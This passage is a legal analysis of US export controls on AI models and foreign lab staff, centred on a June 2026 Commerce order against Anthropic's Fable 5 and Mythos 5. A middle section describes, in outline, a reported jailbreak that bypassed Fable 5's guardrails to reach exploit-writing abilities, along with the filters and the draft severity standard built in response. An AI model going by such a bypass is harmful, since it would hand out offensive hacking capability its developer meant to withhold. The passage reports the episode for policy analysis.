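The evaluators with the greatest exposure also do important safety work, and Bloomfield and colleagues argued in December 2025 that export rules could hinder it. Many of the best biosecurity experts are from Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and a US lab may need authorization to share certain information with them. One round of testing might need several authorizations, because people of different nationalities write the prompts, read the answers and fix the problems. Getting authorization can take a month or more, while competition pushes labs to finish testing within weeks. A lab may then delay its release, use only US citizens and accept weaker tests (though it could legally also use green-card holders and protected individuals), or proceed without authorization and risk penalties.

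The argument is weaker for the EAR than for the ITAR. Certain biological technologies need no EAR license for countries in the Australia Group, a 43-nation arrangement against chemical and biological weapons that includes most Western allies. This would cover many of the experts Bloomfield and colleagues have in mind. The ITAR have some exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but these exclude controlled information about biological agents. A British evaluator might therefore need authorization to see a method for weaponizing anthrax but not to see a method for producing ricin. Both agencies can grant authorizations that last several years, so a lab that applies early doesn't have to wait before every test, though this helps less when it needs a new expert at short notice.

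Bloomfield and colleagues do not describe a test that a lab dropped or delayed because of these rules. Their best evidence of a practical problem is OpenAI's request for general authorizations, and OpenAI would benefit from lighter rules. Still, an application could plausibly take a month when the test itself lasts only a few weeks, and a lab that narrowed its testing as a result would have little reason to announce it.

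Using only American evaluators would not remove all the legal uncertainty. The EAR separately prohibit US persons from knowingly providing services that "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons, anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues think that good-faith testing should fall outside this prohibition, but BIS had not issued explicit guidance when they wrote. An American who gets a model to explain how to modify a pathogen might worry about breaking the law even if no foreign person sees the answer.

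Export rules also give labs a reason to test models before release, because a developer may be responsible if its public model gives controlled biological information to foreign users. To keep that incentive while making tests easier, Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrow EAR license exception and a matching ITAR exemption for approved organizations. The conditions could include allowing access only to people from low-risk countries, screening staff, keeping evaluation records for the government and accepting periodic audits.

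## Is access to a model an export even if no controlled answer appears?

Under the deemed export rule, access to a model is itself an export only if it releases technology or source code to the employee. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic assumed that access is an export. The answer may differ between employees, because some can copy the weights, some read source code, and most only type prompts into an internal tool.

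### Holding the weights

Someone who copies the weights and has the code to run them can use the model on other hardware without the lab's filters or monitoring, and can train it further. But she can learn very little from the weights alone about how the lab made the model.

Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, calls the weights "the actual technology item itself". Harvard Law Review cites him in concluding that access to weights is probably a release of technology. It treats employees who work directly with the weights separately from people who only use the model.

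Rozenshtein's view makes sense as policy, because a lab has little left to protect once someone has copied the weights. The wording of the rule supports it less well, since weights resemble the object code that the rule excludes. His view holds only if the weights are "technology", perhaps as information necessary for using the model or developing a modified version. The word "models" in the EAR's definition of technology adds little support, since Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, traces it back to at least 1996.

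If weights count as object code, a lab can give them to a foreign colleague in its San Francisco office without making a deemed export. Sending the weights to London would still be an ordinary export, because the exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States. If weights count as technology, both are exports. Under either classification, the lab needs a license only if a control covers the weights and the country concerned.

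### The January 2025 control on weights

For almost two years, the EAR contained a control written specifically for model weights. BIS created it through the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as a worldwide licensing framework for advanced computing items, with new controls on certain AI model weights. The E in the weights' classification, ECCN 4E091, put them in the technology group, which would have made it hard to argue that the listed weights were merely object code. According to Mayer Brown, the rule controlled weights rather than models as such, and left open whether a model is technology.

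Sources disagree about whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has rescinded the rule. Harvard Law Review writes that BIS rescinded it in May 2025 and cites a press release announcing the rescission, but a press release doesn't change an agency's regulations. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and intended to rescind it. BIS guidance dated May 31, 2026 still referred to the agency's "non-enforcement policy" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which would make little sense if the rule had already been rescinded.

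ECCN 4E091 remained in the regulations, unenforced, until November 19, 2026. That day, the Bureau of Industry and Security published an interim final rule in the Federal Register, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect immediately. It formally rescinds the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule and states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the provisions removed. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the interim rule also removes section 734.9(l), a related provision that extended US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made items.

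The ECCN entry for model weights still existed in June 2026, but to use it, Commerce would have had to enforce part of a rule that it had publicly disowned. Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce could not easily have classified Anthropic's models under an ECCN because the entry no longer existed, so this changes one detail of its argument.

Since the repeal, no entry specifically lists model weights. If no other entry covers them, they are EAR99, and a lab could normally share them with an Indian colleague without a license. BIS can still require one by sending the lab a special notice. Even without a license requirement, the lab would have its own security reasons for letting very few people copy the weights.

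If a control on weights returned, where a lab stores them would matter too. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that a company can keep controlled technology or source code on foreign servers without exporting it if the material is unclassified, is protected by end-to-end encryption that meets the prescribed standard, and is not intentionally stored in a country under a US arms embargo. An export then occurs only when the company gives someone abroad, or a foreign person in the United States, the means to read the material. This would help with storing backups abroad, but less with running a model there, because the server normally has to decrypt the weights first.

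### Reading the source code

Source code reveals much more than weights do about how a lab builds a model, including its architecture and training procedure. A foreign employee who reads a source code file has received a release.

It is less clear whether permission to open files counts as a release. A new engineer might be able to search millions of lines of code but read only a few hundred in her first week. BIS has taken the position that potential access is not a release, which suggests that the unread files have not been released to her. But she can open a controlled file in seconds, and getting a license takes far longer, so the lab should classify the code before it gives her permission.

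An internal assistant can undermine those permissions. Suppose the lab has connected its coding assistant to all of its code. If an employee who can't open the training code asked the assistant how part of it works and received the relevant lines in reply, the lab would have released source code to her.

### Prompting and the cloud computing opinions

An employee who prompts a model through an internal tool learns less about the model than one with any other kind of access. Harvard Law Review points out that a user sees only the reply, not the weights, architecture or source code. If the reply contains controlled information, the lab has released that information. Otherwise, to treat the exchange as an export, the government has to argue that it released the model itself.

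The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered similar arguments about cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies about how the EAR apply to particular facts. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on them widely. BIS's *Advisory Opinions* page still listed all three in May 2026.

In the first opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) answered a question about companies that rent out computing power over the internet for customers to store data or run programs. BIS concluded that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider did not send the user any commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore didn't have to ask about customers' nationality.

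Although the service itself was outside the EAR, BIS attached some limits. A provider that sent customers controlled software or unpublished technical instructions could still be exporting those items, and the separate restrictions on US persons who knowingly assist weapons work still applied.

The 2011 opinion dealt with a cloud provider whose foreign network administrators might see controlled technology that customers had put on its servers. BIS reasoned that the provider was not the exporter of that technology, so it made no deemed export when an administrator monitored it. The export lawyer Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that someone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology can be a deemed exporter without being an ordinary exporter, which is why the rule uses the word "deemed".

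Burns has a point, and a lab would be unwise to rely heavily on this opinion. The opinion's facts also match only some lab jobs. An employee who checks customers' prompts for misuse is in roughly the administrators' position, because the customers wrote the material, whereas an employee who prompts an internal model receives answers that the lab's own system generated.

The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the situation closest to a chat with a model. Customers used software on the provider's server without downloading it, sending in data and getting processed data back. BIS found no export of software, so it had no basis for requiring a license, even when foreign governments used certain restricted encryption software on a US server. It added that "there may be export of technology in this context". This suggests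 that an employee who uses an AI model does not receive the model itself, but may receive controlled technology in one of its answers.

Latham & Watkins caution that the opinions are specific to their facts, concern the duties of cloud providers, and were not meant as a complete set of rules. In the 2009 opinion, for instance, the provider could not see which application a customer was running, whereas a lab supplies the model and can record each exchange. BIS also reasoned that the customer, not the provider, gets the main benefit from exporting its results. That reasoning doesn't apply to a lab's employee, who uses the model for the lab's benefit.

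The opinions also interpret only the EAR. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), another law firm, wrote that BIS was then the only main export agency to have issued formal guidance on cloud computing. If a lab's model was itself controlled under the ITAR, perhaps because the lab had built it for a weapon system, the lab could not assume that DDTC would agree with BIS.

### Potential access and object code

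On June 3, 2016, BIS published a final rule revising its definitions of "export" and "release". Harvard Law Review quotes BIS's explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. On this view, giving an employee access to a model that could explain how to make a controlled amplifier is not a release of that technology if the employee never asks about amplifiers.

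The same point limits Rozenshtein's suggestion that individual outputs might be "technology". As the Harvard Law Review notes, answers that users haven't asked for don't exist yet. Users have at most potential access to them, so Rozenshtein's theory supports controls on particular answers better than a control on the whole model.

There may be an exception when the lab knows that access will lead to controlled answers. Suppose it gives a foreign chemist an account so that she can elicit production methods that would need a license for her country. The EAR's rule on passwords, which depends on what the person providing them knows, might then apply. The rule covers "access information," which Latham & Watkins note can include even a file location. But that term fits stored files better than answers the model has yet to write, so it's unclear whether the rule covers a login to a model. Either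 way, the lab should get authorization before she starts, because it would need it for the first answer that contains such a method.

The deemed export rule excludes object code, which is another argument against treating prompts as releases. A company can give a foreign employee in the United States a copy of a compiled program, to run whenever she likes, without making a deemed export. An employee who prompts a model on the lab's servers can run it but has no copy, so it would be odd to count prompting as a release when handing over a copy of a program is not one.

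### Copying a model through its answers

The best technical argument for treating access as a release is that users can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. They can do this through distillation, which means sending the model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce will probably argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. The Review cites Anthropic's frequent warnings that foreign labs such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' capabilities by systematic querying.

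The government may have had this in mind in June 2026. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) mentions reporting that officials were partly concerned about a China-linked group's access to Mythos and about an adversary distilling the model. He cautions that the account has a single source and that Anthropic says the issue was never raised.

Harvard Law Review replies that people can also reverse engineer object code to recover source code, though the process is difficult and inefficient, and the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model a release.

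The comparison between object code and model access is imperfect, but the main difference favors the labs. Someone with object code has the entire program and can study it in private indefinitely, while someone distilling a model has to keep querying it, so the lab can notice the volume and close her account. But the EAR expressly exclude object code and have no such exclusion for access to a model. Commerce could argue that an exception for one kind of software is weak evidence of how the rules should treat a new kind of system.

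Even if Commerce won that argument, it would have shown only that bulk copying, such as downloading ten million answers, might be a release. An employee who sends twenty prompts a day about her emails is not reproducing the model. Commerce would also have to identify the controlled item that the downloaded answers help someone develop. Mayer Brown makes a similar criticism of the June directive, which did not identify the items that Anthropic's models were supposedly necessary for. Since the repeal of 4E091, the Commerce Control List no longer has an entry for model weights that could serve as the item.

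Hoefer raises a broader question about whether the export is the weights, the act of running the model or the capability itself. He takes seriously the view that governments should control a dangerous capability early, because they can't take it back once it has spread. Others would restrict a model only if it adds materially to the capabilities adversaries can already get elsewhere. This is a reasonable policy debate, but a capability can be dangerous even if the model's owner hasn't released any technology to the person using it.

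The case against treating an ordinary prompt as a release of the model is considerably stronger under the current wording. To call it a release, BIS would have to depart from its own opinions and stretch the word "reveal" to cover a model whose workings the user never sees. A lawsuit over the June directive has raised the question in federal court.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would add "remote access" to the activities BIS can regulate. BIS would then no longer have to show that access was an export or a release.

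The House of Representatives first passed a version of the bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. According to Latham & Watkins, the House passed a new version on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. In March, the bill was awaiting action by the Senate Banking Committee. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that it had not become law as of November 18. If this Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

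The House text of the bill covers more than Chinese companies renting advanced chips, which is what its sponsors mostly talk about. It applies to a foreign person who uses a network to access an item under US export jurisdiction from a different physical location. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

Suppose an Indian engineer in San Francisco prompts an internal model on servers in Texas. She is a foreign person using a network to reach a model in another location. The definition doesn't require her to be abroad or to learn how the model works. If the model counts as an item under US jurisdiction and the Secretary makes the necessary determination, the bill would appear to let BIS require a license for her access. BIS would first have to write regulations specifying which items and users need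 one. Latham & Watkins notes that the Senate version mentions remote access for training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or certain surveillance, so BIS might begin there.

Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS does not already have the power to regulate remote access. That inference alone is fairly weak, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. But WilmerHale adds that BIS itself had advocated for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed a change in the statute, which counts against the claim that it had the power all along.

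### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

BIS then went ahead without the bill. On November 16, 2026, it put on public display the interim final rule that repealed the control on weights. The main purpose of this rule is to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting computing power that they can't lawfully buy. It adds section 744.24 to the EAR, which requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips and related items if the supplier knows that:

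- the items will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power, and
- that power will go to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies after delivery, so the operator of a foreign data center needs authorization to start using its chips to provide the restricted access. Separately, the rule requires licenses to send advanced chips to five countries where BIS sees a high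 risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, unless the recipient is headquartered in the US.

The new license requirements cover chips, the servers that contain them, and associated software and technology, but not access to a model as such. The press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), uses the administration's new name for AI but describes the subject as access to "chips and servers". The rule's only direct change for model weights is to remove their entry.

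WilmerHale warns that chip suppliers may have to look beyond a data center's immediate customers. A permitted customer might use the rented chips to train or provide a model for a company in China, and the supplier may need a license if it knows about the arrangement. An AI lab that serves Chinese companies from data centers abroad might therefore face questions from its chip supplier or data center operator.

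The way BIS wrote the control matters for the argument about prompts. In most cases the license requirement attaches to a shipment of chips or to a change in their use, which BIS treats as a transfer. BIS didn't say that a customer exports something each time it runs a program. WilmerHale nonetheless sees a significant exception to the 2009 opinion, because the rule appears to regulate the service of providing computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) also reports that BIS claims its 2023 rules already prohibited supplying such computing power to Chinese companies, although many in the industry had thought otherwise. A lab relying on the old cloud opinions should allow for BIS reinterpreting those too.

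The new control does not directly affect most foreign employees at US labs, because it depends on where the company receiving the computing power is headquartered. A Chinese citizen who prompts an internal model at a US-owned lab in San Francisco does not trigger it, because a US company is receiving the computing power.

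## What happened when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026?

Unlike the November rule, Commerce's June order to Anthropic depended on who was using the model, so it affected foreign staff at a US lab. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

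Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, describes how Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist. Even so, a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

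### The June 12 letter

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to notify a single company that specified exports now need a license. Just Security explains that such letters are not new. They usually concern an exporter's dealings with particular parties that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction.

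Lutnick's letter named two models and applied to foreign persons everywhere. "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license," he wrote, in a passage from Bloomberg's report carried by News Times (2026). HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists the transactions that needed one:

- sending or taking a model out of the United States
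- sending it from one foreign country to another
- transferring it within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States.

The last of these covered Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that evening. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note from the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. The order left Americans free to use the models, so the worldwide shutdown resulted from the deadline and the lack of nationality checks. Anthropic did not say publicly whether its American employees kept their access.

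Accounts differ on whether the order covered employees with green cards. Fortune (2026) wrote that it included Anthropic's "own non-citizen employees", and Gizmodo described it as covering anyone who was not a US national. Both descriptions would include green-card holders. Harvard Law Review instead applies the EAR's definition of a foreign person, which excludes them.

Harvard Law Review's reading is almost certainly correct. Lutnick imposed the requirement under the EAR, and HEAL Security quotes the term "foreign person" for releases inside the United States, although it also mentions "non-citizen" staff. Anthropic's statement used "foreign national", but this does not widen the order because the EAR treat that term as a synonym for "foreign person". A Brazilian engineer with a green card could therefore have used Mythos 5 without a license throughout June, if Anthropic had allowed it.

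### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter did not describe the technical problem that prompted it, so the government's account comes mostly from press reports. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Amazon had raised concerns about a jailbreak and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) adds that reviewers at the National Security Agency were also concerned.

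According to Mayer Brown, the reported concern was a way to bypass Fable 5's guardrails and reach the unrestricted abilities underneath, which include finding unknown software flaws and writing working exploits. Amazon may not have been seeking action against Anthropic specifically. Hellard reports in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* that Amazon told Anthropic first and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised broader concerns about frontier models with officials.

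Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on June 12, described a prompt that essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few simple, already known vulnerabilities.

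Anthropic's June 30 post added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail the first statement had left out. But Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, a Chinese intelligence service would have gained nothing from this bypass that it could not get from a Chinese model.

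Those tests are Anthropic's own, and the company had an obvious interest in the result. The government also had a better argument than the one Anthropic was answering. Only Fable 5's filters keep its users from Mythos 5's hacking abilities, so a bypass that exposes something trivial is still evidence that the filters can fail. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behavior.

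This argument is too broad because it applies to every lab. Anthropic claimed that a general standard of recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is probably an exaggeration, since a lab can fix some jailbreaks quickly, but Commerce did not publicly explain what made this one different.

The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5 or Anthropic's staff. An employee who already has Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, has little need to get around Fable 5's filters. Concern about China is a better explanation for including Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials thought some of Anthropic's partners were too closely linked to China. They were reportedly referring to a South Korean telecommunications company. As Hoefer noted, Anthropic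 says officials never raised the issue. Even if officials were right about the partner, a concern about an outside company doesn't explain why the order covered staff in San Francisco.

### The exemption and the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the order. According to Dawn, over 80 security specialists and executives, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, publicly asked the government to lift the order.

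On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. It removed the license requirement for giving Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, to their foreign national employees, "or to Anthropic's foreign national employees". Semafor counts more than 100 US institutions on the list, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

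The second letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, so for four days a foreign employee at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 without a license but needed one for Fable 5, the same model with more filters. Officials probably did not intend this. They were negotiating over the trusted partners, who used Mythos 5, and were still discussing the public release of Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that "a license is no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either model, expressly including deemed exports. Baran reports that Commerce based the decision on Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for current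 and future models. Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic reports that researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI considered the old safeguards that strong, the new filter is unlikely to be the only reason the policy changed.

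| Period in 2026 | Anthropic's foreign staff | Other foreign persons |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 to June 26 | License needed for both models | License needed for both models |
| June 26 to June 30 | License needed for Fable 5 only | License needed for both models, except Mythos 5 at approved organizations |
| From June 30 | No license needed under the June letters | No license needed under the June letters |

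Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, ending the legal restriction on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* says that Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organizations. Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the public, and at that point it had restored access only for the US organizations approved on June 26.

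Anthropic also wrote that it was continuing "to coordinate with the government" on access for its other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad. The June 30 letter did not require a license for this access, but Anthropic had good reason to ask first because Commerce could restrict its models again at short notice. The government therefore kept some influence over who received Mythos 5 after its formal control had ended.

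### Could the two legal grounds support the order?

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute that authorizes the EAR. This section lets Commerce establish interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

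The main dispute about this power is what Commerce must do before using it. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the statute requires before the department identifies a technology as "emerging" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

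Kessler's position has some logic, because a power to impose interim controls in an emergency would be of little use if Commerce had to finish a long public process first. But if Commerce can skip the process whenever it calls a control interim, the process no longer limits which technologies it can treat as emerging. Commerce's argument would be stronger if it had used the interim period to start a review, but it instead ended the control after private negotiations with one company.

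The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. According to Mayer Brown, this section lets BIS require a license for specific exports if it finds an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence end user", or serve a "military-intelligence end use", in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Such a rule can justify some controls on exports to friendly countries, because diversion often happens through a third country. For example, a company in South Korea might lawfully receive a model and then pass its login details to someone in China. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

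A license requirement for every foreign person in the world is much harder to justify on those grounds. Commerce would have to argue that access posed an unacceptable risk whether the user was a customer with Chinese connections, a hospital in Norway, or a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's own office. Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for applying these grounds regardless of country or end use.

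Commerce could reply that it had to act before it could sort safe users from dangerous ones, and that access through an online account is unusually easy to pass on. Those reasons might justify a very short worldwide pause, but they become less convincing each day the order stays in force, particularly for employees Anthropic had already hired and could identify. Two weeks later, Commerce listed approved organizations, which showed that it could write a narrower rule. Section 744.22(b) could probably support controls on the named countries and on customers with a plausible link to them, but it is a weak basis for the order Lutnick issued.

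Both grounds also require an export or transfer to license, and an ordinary prompt probably does not release the model. The government would have a stronger case with an employee who could copy the weights than with one who used the model through a chat window, but Lutnick's order did not distinguish between them.

Harvard Law Review also suggests the defense that the EAR exclude software its owner has widely disseminated. Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic. But those users could only send prompts to the model and could not copy it or pass it on, so Anthropic had widely distributed the service but not the software. The defense would be even weaker for Mythos 5, which few people could use.

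### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, so the court challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal district court in Washington, DC, on June 23. It had built its product with Fable 5 and employed Canadian engineers working from Canada. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion asked the court to vacate the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement.

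MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion mainly argues that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA, partly on the grounds that using a model remotely is not a release.

Legion also relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind many US sanctions. IEEPA bars the government from controlling "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. This claim looks weaker than the first because Lutnick relied on ECRA, which has no such limit, according to Harvard Law Review. Legion would first have to show why a limit in IEEPA governs an order issued under ECRA.

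Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and there is no public report of a ruling. The withdrawal gives the government a strong argument that the case is moot, since Legion has its model back and the court has no order left to vacate. Legion could reply that a defendant usually cannot end a case by stopping conduct it remains free to resume, and Commerce expressly kept that freedom. If the court accepts the government's argument, the legality of the June order will remain undecided until Commerce issues another one and someone sues in time.

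### What the order did to staff and to other labs

Anthropic's foreign employees needed a license for Mythos 5 for two weeks and for Fable 5 for 18 days. These were the company's newest models, and staff had used Mythos 5 extensively before its release. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the work it lost or said how many people the order covered. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* cites a count of 219 approved H-1B beneficiaries between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That count omits people on other visas and may include people who have since left or obtained green cards.

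Even a short ban can affect an employee's job. Suppose an engineer from India was testing Mythos 5's safeguards on June 12. Unless Anthropic got a license for her, she would have had to stop that evening or work on an older model, while an American colleague could legally continue. The order made no exception for safety testing, even though the government's complaint was about a safeguard that had failed.

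The order also showed other labs what could happen to them. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI described this as a "short-term step" taken at the government's request. Axios reports that OpenAI considered the government's reviews unsustainable. OpenAI accepted the restricted launch without a public order like Anthropic's, but the available accounts do not show how much the Anthropic episode influenced its decision.

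The Financial Times and The Information have reported that officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models. The June 26 letter suggests that Commerce did not then see Anthropic's foreign staff as the main danger, because they were among the first it exempted, before the general public regained access to Fable 5. Still, the June order had already shown that the government could cut off a lab's foreign staff in one evening, without publishing a rule or naming any employee as a risk.

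Outsiders might not know whether Commerce had sent another lab a similar letter. As Just Security notes, the government does not publish is-informed letters, and the public learned the details of Anthropic's letter because the company announced the order and journalists obtained a copy. The House members asked Lutnick whether he had sent equivalent letters to other developers or planned to.

### A review process and the risk of a repeat

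The government had already begun to set up an alternative on June 2, ten days before the letter, when the president signed an executive order establishing voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing frontier models. Axios reports that the order also gave agencies until August to create a formal process for assessing models' cyber capabilities. The government has not yet published the resulting framework, so a lab cannot look up which test results would lead to a restriction or whether its foreign staff could keep working during a review.

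Anthropic's June 30 commitments give some idea of what such a process might involve. The company promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

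- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort someone needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. Government testers might score it differently, but they would at least have to say which criterion they disagreed about. However, the standard measures jailbreaks, so it would not help Commerce decide whether a lab's own employees should have access to a model without the usual safeguards.

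Mayer Brown suggests a more conventional approach, in which BIS would identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items that do not yet have their own entry. Every lab could then check its models against the same thresholds. Commerce would still have to decide whether the control applied to weights, to access or to both.

Anthropic has warned investors that the government could act against it again. On October 26, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that the company's views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Hindustan Times reports that the listed risks include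 licensing restrictions and "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel".

Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026) identifies a related warning that new rules could stop Anthropic from serving customers linked to China, require technical controls on access, and limit where it deploys its models. Earlier in October, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic's prospectus described possible revenue losses and business disruption from government action.

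Companies list many risks in these filings that never materialize, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the passages are poor evidence that officials are planning another order or any action on visas. But Anthropic had already faced licensing restrictions like those in the warning once that year, and the June 30 letter left Commerce free to impose them again.

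## When does an employee need a license, and who is liable without one?

Commerce has withdrawn the June letters, but the ordinary rules still apply to foreign staff at Anthropic and at every other US lab. Before a lab lets an employee see a piece of technical information, it has to work through five questions:

1. Which regulations cover the information, and under which entry?
2. Is the employee a foreign person and, if so, which country or countries would the release count as an export to?
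3. Does that entry need a license for that country?
4. Does an exception or exclusion remove the requirement?
5. If not, will the agency grant a license?

Many cases end at the first or second question, because the information isn't on either control list or because the employee is not a foreign person. A lab that checks citizenship first will tend to keep foreign staff away from work they could lawfully do.

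### Five employees, one answer

Suppose five employees of the same lab read the new combination of techniques in the amplifier reply, the part that was probably controlled under ECCN 3E001. Assume for simplicity that exporting the technology requires a license for China, India and Iran but not for Canada or the United Kingdom.

The first employee is a Chinese citizen who works in San Francisco on an H-1B visa. The release counts as an export to China, so the lab needs a license unless an exception applies. Just Security explains that some EAR exceptions let companies release controlled technology to nationals of partner countries, but that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The lab therefore has to apply for a license and keep her from seeing the answer until BIS decides.

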